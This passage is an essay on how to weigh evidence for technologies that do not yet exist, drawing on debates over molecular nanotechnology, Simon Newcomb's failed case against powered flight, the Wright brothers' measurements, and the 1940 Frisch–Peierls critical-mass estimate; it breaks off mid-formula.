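# Evidence standards for claims about technologies that do not yet exist

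## What can count as evidence before a machine exists

A standard of evidence is a rule for what kind and amount of support a claim needs before people believe it or act on it. If a machine exists, people can test it by running it. If it works, that proves such a machine is possible, whatever theory anyone held beforehand. But people often have to judge a technology before it exists. Scientists, investors and governments took sides on powered flight before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and on the atomic bomb before the first test in 1945. They have argued for decades about fusion power stations, molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build products by placing molecules one at a time) and the space elevator (a cable that vehicles would climb from the ground to beyond geostationary orbit). Forecasts about future AI systems raise the same difficulty.

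### Four claims that debates run together

Someone who says that a new machine "is possible" may mean any of these:

1. Known physics permits the device.
2. People can make it with tools they have or can foresee.
3. Somebody will make it by a given date.
4. Once it exists, it will have certain effects.

A claim that a device is feasible, meaning that somebody could build it, covers physics and tools. It doesn't cover when the device would be built, which also depends on money, effort and luck, or what effects it would have, which depend on prices and how buyers use it.

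Suppose an engineer proposes a pocket machine that draws drinking water out of desert air. In air at 30°C and 20 per cent humidity, the thermodynamic minimum is about 225 kilojoules per litre, which a 100-watt solar panel supplies in under forty minutes. So physics permits the machine. But the design needs a membrane that nobody has made, and the energy calculation doesn't show whether anybody can make it. Until someone does, the engineer can claim only that the machine would work if it had a membrane with the stated properties. Even if a chemist makes a square centimetre of the membrane next year, that won't establish when the machine will be on sale. And even if everyone had one, drought could still ruin farmers, because they need water by the tonne.

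In practice, people do move from claiming that a technology is physically possible to claiming when it will arrive and what effects it will have. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticises K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who has made the case for molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s, for doing this. Hanson accepts the physics but argues that it is compatible with very different timelines. Technology might grow steadily for a few more centuries before it reaches Drexler's machines, or growth might slow tenfold and reaching them might take millennia. Hanson guessed that the field had made 10 to 30 per cent of the necessary progress in 27 years, which would leave one to three centuries to go. On effects, Drexler expected that people with radical abundance would feel they had enough and would have less reason to fight. Hanson replied that most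 economists gave up on that idea long ago.

Drexler is sometimes more cautious about dates, writing in an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School that the path to this technology "will not be short". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, holds that commercial and military competition will push important technologies to the limits of physical law, though nobody can predict confidently how, when or at what cost. Because this claim depends on what people will do, it needs evidence about competition as well as physics.

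### The kinds of evidence

Before a working device exists, people in these debates draw on about seven kinds of evidence. The most vivid is the existence proof, something already in the world, often in nature, that does the job the inventor has in mind. Birds were one for flight, and the Foresight Institute cites the molecular machinery of living cells as one for nanotechnology. An existence proof shows that the job is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how to do the job by other means, since birds grow from eggs and aeroplanes have to be built. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives another example. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so physical things can double that fast, but Epoch AI rates this, on its own, as weak evidence about how fast AI could change the physical world.

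Calculation from accepted laws needs no precursor in nature. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued on paper that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before one first got to space. The core of the argument is a single equation,

v = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with full tanks and m₁ its mass with empty ones. Escape from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.5, so the full rocket must weigh some 12 times as much as the empty one (ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb). Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre per second, and the ratio becomes 73,000. The equation thus rules out one fuel and leaves the other open. What it omits is the usual weakness of such work: it has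 no term for a tank that leaks or an engine that melts.

A scaling argument uses the way quantities change with size, power or effort to predict what a larger or stronger system will do. If every dimension of an animal doubles, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its bones rises only fourfold, so an elephant cannot be built like an enlarged mouse. Such arguments are quick and often right, as long as one law governs the whole range and the designer keeps the same shape. They fail when another effect becomes dominant. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machines, begins its treatment of physics with scaling laws for mechanical, electromagnetic and thermal systems and sets out "major corrections" for each.

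Experiments can also provide a partial demonstration, showing that one component or step works without the whole device. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists five milestones on the way to Drexler's kind of manufacturing: driving a chemical reaction by mechanical positioning, then using that method to make a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and finally an object large enough to see. Experimenters have passed the first. Don Eigler's group spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 a Japanese group picked single silicon atoms off a surface and put them back. Rintamaki found no motors made this way. A partial demonstration is firm evidence about its own step, but the remaining steps may be harder.

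A figure of merit can track progress across a series of experiments. It is a measurable number that shows how far present devices fall short of the goal, such as the ratio of energy out to energy in for a fusion experiment. Advocates and skeptics can both check progress this way without trusting each other. The number can also mislead, because a device may reach the target and still cost too much or break too soon, and the last tenfold improvement may take longer than the one before.

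Expert opinion gives outsiders access to knowledge they cannot check, but an expert on one of the four claims may be a layman on the others. Experts can also be inconsistent. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes two remarks by Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and Drexler's best-known critic. In October 2000, Smalley said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Eleven months later, he said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle, who advocate such machines, paired the remarks to make a debating point, and the pairing does not refute Smalley's chemistry. But it does suggest that the value of an eminent scientist's verdict depends mostly on the argument behind it.

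A final kind of evidence is the reference class, a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely a new claim is to prove true. Reference classes help correct for enthusiasm, because most inventors believe their own case is special. But the estimate depends on which class someone chooses. In 1900, an aeroplane could be grouped with machines that had killed or disappointed their makers, or with machines meant to do what animals already did. Epoch AI calls the resulting argument over which class to use "reference class tennis".

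### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering is Drexler's name for designing devices that nobody can yet make, in order to learn what known physics would allow. *Radical Abundance Quotes*, a collection of passages from his 2013 book, gives three rules for it: explore systems of kinds that current tools cannot build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. The second rule excludes the most. *Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo, 1994), an essay titled after another name for the method, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts because they would need a scientific discovery and not just better engineering.

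Engineers design around what they do not know. A model that is off by 10 per cent for unknown reasons is a research problem for a scientist, but an engineer, in Drexler's example, adds a 50 per cent margin of safety and continues with the design. If a strut must carry 100 units of load, the engineer designs it to carry 150, so it can still carry 135 if it is 10 per cent weaker than predicted. If a material's behaviour is unknown, the engineer uses a different one, even if it performs worse.

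A design made this way deliberately gives up performance, so its result is a lower bound on what future engineers with better knowledge should be able to do, not a forecast that they will do it. Szabo stresses this difference between "can" and "will" in his essay, and Drexler illustrates it with rockets in an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the skills or the metalworking to build a large space vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. From that they concluded, confidently and correctly, that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

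Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying signals around the world from three satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before it happened. It is harder to say how often the method succeeds. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked its examples to make the point and that the record might look far worse if the failures were visible too.

Wide margins protect against wrong numbers but do little against an omission, such as an overlooked chemical reaction that seizes every bearing. Freitas and Merkle answer this objection with a calculation by Drexler, in which a machine has five essential subsystems and engineers have ten candidate designs for each. Every design has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. All ten candidates for a given subsystem fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, so the chance that every subsystem has at least one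 workable design is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵, or about 0.995.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the candidates being independent. If the ten candidates for a subsystem all work or all fail together because they share a weakness, they count as one, and the answer falls to 0.5⁵, about 3 per cent. If they are independent but each has a 10 per cent chance, the answer is about 12 per cent. The calculation also leaves out whether parts that work separately will work together. It is therefore a reply to a critic who thinks that one flaw in one drawing defeats the whole idea, but not to one who suspects a common flaw, because it assumes there is none.

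### Why impossibility is harder to show

An impossibility argument holds that no device of a given kind can work, whatever its design. According to Drexler, a universal physical theory has the form "for all potential physical systems", so one counterexample disproves it, while an engineering design has the form "there exists a potential physical system", so one positive example proves it. An impossibility argument is a "for all" claim, so it has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. It is easy to rule out only the designs one can picture without noticing the gap, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane is the standard warning.

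Some arguments can show that a machine is impossible before anyone tries to build it. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines however their wheels and magnets are arranged, so nobody has to inspect each new design. A useful check is whether an argument's premises mention particular parts. An argument that depends on the weight of a steam engine or the width of a gripper applies only to machines with that engine or gripper.

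One working device proves that a technology is feasible, while proving it impossible requires ruling out every design, but this asymmetry helps proponents less than they sometimes assume. A drawing does not prove feasibility, because every part has to function and a single overlooked fault could make the device fail. A sceptic can also make the more modest claim that the proponent has not yet shown the technology to be feasible, which does not require examining every design. If the evidence is inconclusive, which side loses depends on who has the burden of proof, and the asymmetry does not determine that.

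### Extraordinary claims

Many people assign the burden of proof using a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory makes the sound idea in this slogan exact. The odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a laboratory result is 20 times more probable if a proposed machine is feasible than if it is not. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the machine is feasible now has odds of 1 to 50, a probability of about 2 per cent. Another who started with odds of 1 to 4 now has odds of 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent. Both reasoned correctly and agree about the result, so their disagreement comes entirely from the odds they started with.

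A claim is extraordinary only relative to some background belief, and the parties usually dispute which one to use. A rocket that leaves the Earth was outlandish compared with the vehicles of 1903, but it was a routine consequence of Newton's mechanics, which made it outlandish to claim that no rocket could ever do it. Sceptics who assert impossibility therefore need to explain their starting odds just as enthusiasts do. People also call a claim extraordinary because its effects would be enormous. That is a good reason to check it carefully, since wrongly acting and wrongly waiting would both do more harm, but large effects alone do not make the physics less likely to be right.

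Two readings of *Nanosystems* show how much a judgment of its designs can depend on what they are compared with. Szabo compared them with mature physics and chemistry, found that they needed no new discoveries, and judged them better founded than the climate and population projections on which governments base policy. Thirty years later, Rintamaki thought the mathematics held up well enough to be interesting, but found a handful of relevant experiments in the laboratory record and planned to stay "quite skeptical" about the last milestone, a large object, until one existed.

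## Powered flight: an impossibility argument that failed

In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb, then among the best-known scientists in the United States, published an essay in *McClure's Magazine* on whether people would ever travel by air. He published a second in the weekly *Independent* on 22 October 1903. Two weeks before the second essay, Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had launched a full-size flying machine that fell straight into the Potomac River. Eight weeks after the essay, the Wright brothers flew. Newcomb combined the two essays in the last chapter of a 1906 book. Most of the physics in them is correct, but the conclusion was wrong.

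### The case against the aeroplane

Newcomb's 1901 essay *Is the Airship Coming?* compares two flying machines of identical design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but its wings have only four times the area. Its engine gives more than four times the power but less than eight. Making the parts thinner would save weight but reduce strength. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly. Animals seemed to fit the pattern, since most fliers are insects and the largest is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. Newcomb argued that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man.

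The later version, in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), adds an example. An inventor makes a flying machine that fits in a watch case and can carry a button around the room. When he doubles each of its dimensions, the machine weighs eight times as much, but its wings can support only four times the original total weight. It can therefore carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. Newcomb asked how many times the machine could be enlarged this way before it could no longer lift itself.

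Other objections concerned what would happen after takeoff. Only speed holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slows down begins to fall. "How is he ever going to stop?" Newcomb asked in 1903, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). An engine failure would kill everyone on board, whereas a steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives. Even with a working machine, a Bostonian could hardly reach New York faster or more cheaply than by train. This last objection is about the effects of flight and doesn't show that a machine couldn't fly.

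Newcomb also attacked a bad argument on the other side: "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." Inventors had produced the telegraph and the telephone, but not the wonders people had sought for centuries. Squaring the circle had resisted mathematicians for thousands of years before they proved it impossible. Newcomb was right that successes elsewhere do not make a particular machine feasible. But his case against flight rested on a list of failures and a scaling law, not on a proof that covered every construction, as the mathematicians' did. He partly conceded this in the 1903 essay. According to the text in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he did not claim that past experience made the pessimistic conclusion necessary, and he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that would let people fly between continents.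 The 1906 book changes "quite likely" to "not impossible".

The geologist Joseph Le Conte had argued more directly from animals in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. He wrote that the heaviest flying birds weigh about 50 pounds, that evolution had not produced heavier ones despite having a very long time to do so, and that no engineer could expect to build anything as efficient as a bird. He concluded that a machine could not fly, because with its engine, fuel and operator it would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. He revised the argument in 1894 to take account of new experiments on flat surfaces driven quickly through the air. His original argument had treated the absence of heavier flying birds as a limit on engineering, although a bird has to power itself with muscle and find its own food, and a machine does not. Palaeontologists have since found extinct flying animals that weighed well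 over 50 pounds, so the limit was wrong even for animals.

### What happens when a flying machine doubles in size

The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. If a builder doubles every dimension and keeps the same shape and angle, C does not change, S becomes 4S and the weight W becomes 8W. The new speed v′ must then satisfy

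½ρ(v′)²(4S)C = 8W = 8 × ½ρv²SC,

which gives (v′)² = 2v², or v′ = √2 v. The larger machine can support itself by flying about 41 per cent faster.

This costs power. The engine has to overcome drag D, the air's resistance, which at a fixed shape and angle is a fixed fraction of the lift. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the power needed per unit of weight is

P/W = (D/L)v,

and this also rises by √2. The machine as a whole needs 8√2, or about 11.3, times the power.

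Newcomb's scaling argument, that the larger wings can support only four times the weight, holds only if both machines fly at the same speed. He never stated that condition, although a few pages earlier in the 1906 chapter he had granted that an inclined plane moving fast enough will "bear any required weight".

With speed restored, a real difficulty remains. If the machine needs 11.3 times the power and the larger engine gives less than eight times as much, then any particular combination of engine and airframe has a largest size at which it can fly. The Wrights had met this effect as boys, when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter driven by rubber bands. Wright and Wright (1908), in *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, recalled that the larger the toy, the less it flew. (They put the power needed for a doubling at eight times, which is somewhat too low.)

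But the law does not limit flying machines to the size of an insect. Suppose the watch-case machine weighs one ounce and flies at 10 feet per second. A 750-pound machine is 12,000 times as heavy, so each of its dimensions is about 23 times as large, and both its speed and its power per pound must be greater by a factor of √23, or about 4.8. It would have to fly at 48 feet per second, roughly the speed of the Wrights' first flight. The same calculation counters Le Conte's argument, since a 750-pound machine with the shape of a 50-pound bird would need only about 57 per cent more power per pound. Whether an engine could supply that much was a question for engine builders, and Newcomb offered no figures to answer it in either essay.

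The law also applies only to copies of one design at different sizes. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could escape it by changing the design as the machine grew, for example by combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, and explained that the law applied to machines "on the same model throughout". An impossibility argument has to cover every design, so he should then have stopped claiming to have shown that flight was impossible. He nevertheless ended the chapter by declaring that the impossibility of flying people long distances with any combination of known substances, machinery and forces had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact can be.

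Newcomb also assumed that stiffness had to come from the material. In 1901 he wanted a metal that could be made into a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, weighing no more than a ton and stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size would nearly meet the weight limit, at about 1.1 tonnes, but it would sag like cloth. The Wrights stretched cloth over light wooden frames and braced one wing above another with struts and wires, so that the stiffness came from the structure.

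### Engines, gliders and models

Chanute (1904) is a survey of the field by Octave Chanute, an engineer who built gliders and advised the Wrights. It gives enough figures to track engine weight per horsepower, the quantity that mattered. The Wright figure in this table assumes that their motor kept to its planned limit of 200 pounds, and the airship figures include accessories.

| Year | Machine | Motor | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
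|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Giffard's airship | steam | 3 | 154 |
| 1884 | Tissandier's airship | electric | 1½ | 411 |
| 1885 | *La France*, airship | electric | 9 | 130 |
| 1897 | Ader's aeroplane | steam | 40 | 7 |
| 1903 | Wright aeroplane | petrol | 12 | 17 |

By 1897 an engine existed that was lighter for its power than the one that flew in 1903. Clément Ader's machine still failed, and Chanute blamed its defective balance. Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound steam aeroplane had also failed in 1894. It ran along a track with a second rail above it to hold it down. At 36 miles per hour the air supported its whole weight, and on the last run the lift tore up about 100 feet of the upper rail. Newcomb knew of Maxim's trials and took Maxim's failure to continue them as evidence against flight. But a four-ton machine had produced more than enough lift to leave the ground, which is hard to reconcile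 with a law under which the first flyer would be the size of a watch.

Birds were the oldest evidence for human flight, but weaker evidence than gliders. Newcomb observed that a bird's brain and nerves are part of its working body, while an aeroplane has to carry a man of 150 pounds as dead weight. This is a fair reason to doubt that birds prove human flight possible, but it applies much less to gliders. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, is said to have made more than 2,000 glides from hillsides between 1891 and 1896, so wings could support a man at a modest speed. Each glide also ended in a landing without an engine, which bears on Newcomb's worries about stopping and engine failure. Lilienthal died in a fall in 1896, which showed that the danger was real, but a gust of wind caused the fall.

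Gliding also provides an estimate of the engine power needed for flight. Suppose a glider and pilot weigh 250 pounds and move at 44 feet per second, losing one foot of height for every eight they travel. Gravity then does 250 × 44/8 = 1,375 foot-pounds of work each second, or 2.5 horsepower. A propeller that delivered the same power to the air would keep the glider level if the engine added no weight.

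*Story of Experiments in Mechanical Flight* describes Langley's three years of measurements on a large steam-driven turntable, which he published in 1891. He found that one horsepower could sustain over 200 pounds at about 60 feet per second, given an ideal plane in exactly horizontal flight. He warned that losses in a real machine would leave only a half to a quarter of the engine's power, which reduces the figure to between 50 and 100 pounds. An engine weighing about 10 pounds per horsepower seemed possible, so there was still power to spare. Langley thought the harder part would be steering the machine and landing it safely.

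Langley then built steam-driven models without a pilot. Three flights in 1896 covered about three-quarters of a mile each, and the models, which weighed roughly 25 to 30 pounds, came down undamaged. The flights were strong but partial evidence on lift, power and balance in calm weather, and weak evidence on control, because nobody was on board to make corrections. They refuted Newcomb's prediction about watchmakers and insects five years before he published it in his 1901 essay, which does not mention the models.

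### The Wrights' measurements

The Wrights began with gliders because, as they put it, others had been mounting costly machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage. They let the pilot twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and the wind restored the balance. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, which works less well as a machine grows because the disturbing forces increase and the pilot's weight does not. With wing-warping, the correcting forces grow along with the disturbing ones. This was also a scaling argument, which the brothers used to choose between two designs.

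The Wright brothers' 1901 glider nearly ended the project. According to NASA, they had designed it to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, but it could barely lift its own weight of 100 pounds. NASA puts the measured lift at a third of the prediction. Chanute watched the trials and told the brothers that their workmanship was not at fault, which left errors in the published data as the remaining explanation.

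Engineers of the time calculated lift using a pressure coefficient where the modern formula has ½ρ. The accepted value, 0.005, dated back to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who had worked on windmills. The Wrights concluded from their own flights that 0.0033 was closer, and the modern value is 0.00326. Langley and others had already measured similar values. This correction alone reduces the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, which accounts for about half of the shortfall.

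The brothers also suspected Lilienthal's table of lift coefficients. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, made its balances from hacksaw blades and bits of wire. They measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees. To their surprise, Lilienthal's table proved largely correct. Much of the remaining error had come from applying it to wings of a different shape.

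The Wrights found that a square plane gave more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, a result so odd that they almost doubted their instruments. If it was true, a weather vane with two planes set at 80 degrees to each other should not point straight into the wind, because any small turn would push it further round. They built one, and it behaved as predicted. In 1902 they built a new glider from the corrected figures and made nearly a thousand glides in two months, some of over 600 feet.

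The Wright brothers could now design a powered machine by calculation before building it. Their first design allowed for eight horsepower and a total weight of about 600 pounds, including the pilot, though Orville Wright later gave the weight as 550. That is 69 to 75 pounds per horsepower, within the range that Langley's corrected estimate allows. No manufacturer offered a motor they trusted, so they built one with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it on the test block in six weeks. It gave 12 horsepower after running for a minute, which allowed the weight to rise to 750 or 800 pounds, as Orville Wright explains in *The Early History of the Airplane*.

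The Wrights also needed to know how much of the 12 horsepower would go into propelling the machine. They had allowed 5 per cent for friction in the chains that drove the propellers. Chanute, visiting the camp in 1903, said that engineers usually allowed 20 per cent, which would have more than used up the reserve. The brothers hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side, measured the extra weight needed to move it, and got 5 per cent again. Their propellers turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work. That left about 7.5 horsepower (12 × 0.95 × 0.66), or 92 pounds of thrust at 45 feet per second. A 750-pound machine could then fly level if its drag stayed below about an eighth of its weight.

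The Wright brothers' machine flew four times on 17 December 1903. The first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground against a wind of about 20 miles per hour. The machine carried about 62 pounds per horsepower, while Chanute's figures for powered models, all of them far smaller, range from 30 to 55. Under Newcomb's law the larger machine should have done worse, but it did better because it was a better design. Stopping required no new discovery either. By 1908 the pilot routinely switched off the motor high in the air, glided down and slid to rest within 100 feet.

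### Why Langley's failures proved little

After Newcomb's first essay, the most public evidence against powered flight came from Langley's full-size machine, which failed on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. How much should an observer have concluded from those failures about whether powered flight was possible?

How strongly a failed launch counts against the possibility of powered flight depends on how much more probable the failure would be if flight were impossible than if it were merely difficult. Suppose an untried machine has a 90 per cent chance of failing on its first launch if powered flight is possible, and is certain to fail if it is not. Someone who initially gave flight a 50 per cent chance of being possible should lower that to about 47 per cent after one failure. A second failure of the same machine is even weaker evidence if it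 has the same cause as the first.

At the end of 1893, Langley's team tried nine times to launch a model aircraft from a houseboat and never got it into the air. They needed most of another year to devise a launcher that worked, and the successful flights came two years after that. The failed launches of 1893 did not show that the model was incapable of flight.

Chanute thought that the launching gear had also caused the failures of 1903, and wrote that they did not prove the machine worthless. The design may still have been bad. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, a chapter from a history of aeronautics, calls the aeroplane "really capable of flight", but Chanute inferred from photographs that Langley had enlarged the models of 1896, which must have made the result "very frail". If so, the square-cube law contributed to the failures, because Langley had built a bigger machine on roughly the same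 plan, as the law assumes. That would be a reason to strengthen the frame or change the plan. It would be weak evidence about the Wrights' machine, which had a different structure, a different method of control and a pilot with years of practice.

### Disbelief after success

The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion. Their success changed that opinion slowly. In the spring of 1904 they invited the Dayton newspapers to a trial, and about a dozen reporters came. The wind was too light, the engine ran badly and the machine slid off the end of its track. Several reporters returned the next day and saw a glide of 60 feet. When they later heard of flights lasting several minutes, they took little interest, because airships had flown for longer and they saw no important difference between an airship and the Wrights' machine.

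By October 1905 the Wright brothers had flown 24 miles without landing. In January 1906 Scientific American, in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, refused to rely on French reports of their flights. The magazine argued that Langley's model had never flown more than a mile, that the Wrights would neither publish proof nor fly in public, and that determined American reporters could not have missed such flights near a large town.

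The demand for proof was reasonable, but the argument from silence was weaker. A lack of press reports counts against an event only if reporters would have gone to look and understood what they saw, and the Dayton reporters had stopped looking. Sources disagree about how far the Wrights were to blame for the lack of coverage. East Carolina University says they deliberately avoided the press and photographers, who might have discovered how they controlled the machine. The editor's introduction to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an article by their authorised biographer, Kelly, finds his case that they were not secretive convincing. Both accounts can be partly right. The brothers flew beside a road with a tram line, in view of hundreds of people, but they withheld photographs and technical details because they were trying to sell an invention that patents did not yet protect.

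The Wrights had sent the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen eyewitnesses, and Scientific American then mailed each of them a list of questions. The magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported in April that eleven had replied, while the leading German aeronautical journal was still calling the story an American bluff. In December the magazine ran an editorial on the brothers' work, listed in Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* as "Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane". Testimony had moved the magazine from suspicion to acceptance within a year.

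Most other people did not believe the Wrights could fly until the flights of 1908. Newspaper correspondents watched the brothers in North Carolina that May, and later in the year Wilbur flew before crowds in France while Orville flew for the US Army near Washington. These flights added little to what the flights of 1905 had already shown about lift or power, but strangers could now see them for themselves and no longer had to decide whether to trust two bicycle makers and their neighbours.

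Newcomb died in July 1909. Two years later the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) printed Newcomb's supposed demonstration beside the news and noted that the machine had required no new force or material. The magazine was more careful about usefulness, and expected flying machines to have a future in transport where speed mattered more than cost.

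## The atomic bomb: acting on a calculation

The Wright brothers could test wings, propellers and controls cheaply before they risked a flight. Nobody could test a small atomic bomb first, because less than a critical mass of material does not explode. By July 1945, when there was enough material for a test, the United States had spent most of the nearly two billion dollars the project would cost. The British and American governments had committed themselves years earlier based on calculations, some of which contained badly wrong numbers.

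### A chain reaction without an element

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He based this on experiments in which physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them. Nearly all the protons missed, so accelerating them took far more energy than the few hits released. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to projectiles that the experimenter has to supply one by one.

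Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem it described. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could grow without an outside supply of neutrons. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he knew of no element that behaved this way. His claim depended on such an element existing, and Rutherford had given no argument that none could exist.

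At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, some 50 million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns. A chain reaction, though, depends on how many neutrons each fission releases. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot, Szilard and others found these neutrons independently in Paris and New York, according to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021), and by early 1940 the best estimate was 2.3 per fission, which meant that uranium met Szilard's condition.

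It was still unclear what anyone could build with nuclear fission. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and Niels Bohr had argued that the fissions caused by slow neutrons occurred in the uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), quotes an assessment from the spring of 1940 that experiments had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, but were even further from disproving it.

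A bomb looked less likely than a reactor. Slow neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach their next nucleus. In that time the hot uranium would burst its container and expand, the neutrons would escape, and the explosion would be no stronger than one from ordinary explosives. This was a sound argument against a bomb that used slow neutrons, but it didn't cover one that used fast neutrons.

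### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch had moved to Birmingham, where Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, had published a formula in 1939 for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Peierls had put no numbers into the formula. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235.

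To answer, they needed the fission cross-section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron for the purpose of causing fission. Physicists measure it in barns, where one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, took it to be 10 barns, with 2.3 neutrons per fission, a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and no appreciable scattering (collisions in which the neutron merely bounces off). At that density a cubic centimetre contains n = 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, so a neutron travels on average

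λ = 1/(nσ) = 1/(3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

before it causes a fission. Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

They also answered the objection about time. Fast neutrons would multiply in about four billionths of a second, about 25,000 times faster than slow ones, so much of the energy would be released before the metal could fly apart. They estimated that five kilograms of the metal would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. Drexler has compared his studies of nanotechnology with calculations from before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

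The true critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, more than 70 times Frisch and Peierls's figure. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, attributes most of the error to their value for the fission cross-section. The true value is about 1.2 barns for fast neutrons, but nobody had yet measured it for pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and a French experiment had found a cross-section of 10 to 11 barns for collisions of all kinds in natural uranium. If every collision caused fission, the fission cross-section would equal the cross-section for all collisions, and there would be no scattering to consider.

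*Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is harsher, describing both assumptions as physically wrong and in conflict with data known at the time. But the two mistakes worked in opposite directions. With the modern cross-section and density, Frisch and Peierls's method gives a critical mass of about 190 kilograms, which is too high, mainly because scattering keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite its result.

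### Why the error did little harm

The decision did not depend on the exact mass. Earlier estimates for natural uranium had run to tens of tonnes, which no aircraft could carry. Frisch and Peierls had to show that a bomb would need little enough pure uranium-235 for a factory to supply and an aircraft to carry. Both 600 grams and 46 kilograms are small enough.

Were they merely lucky? The evidence available in 1940 suggests not entirely. The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium at a neutron energy too low to split much uranium-238. If uranium-235 caused all of it, the isotope's cross-section was about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick thought this might be too low, since the nucleus itself has a geometric area of about 1.7 barns, and Bohr expected that area to be the upper limit. A formula that physicists used at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb,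 shows what those limits imply:

r = πf / (n√(3(ν − 1)σ_Tσ_F)), where f = 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T).

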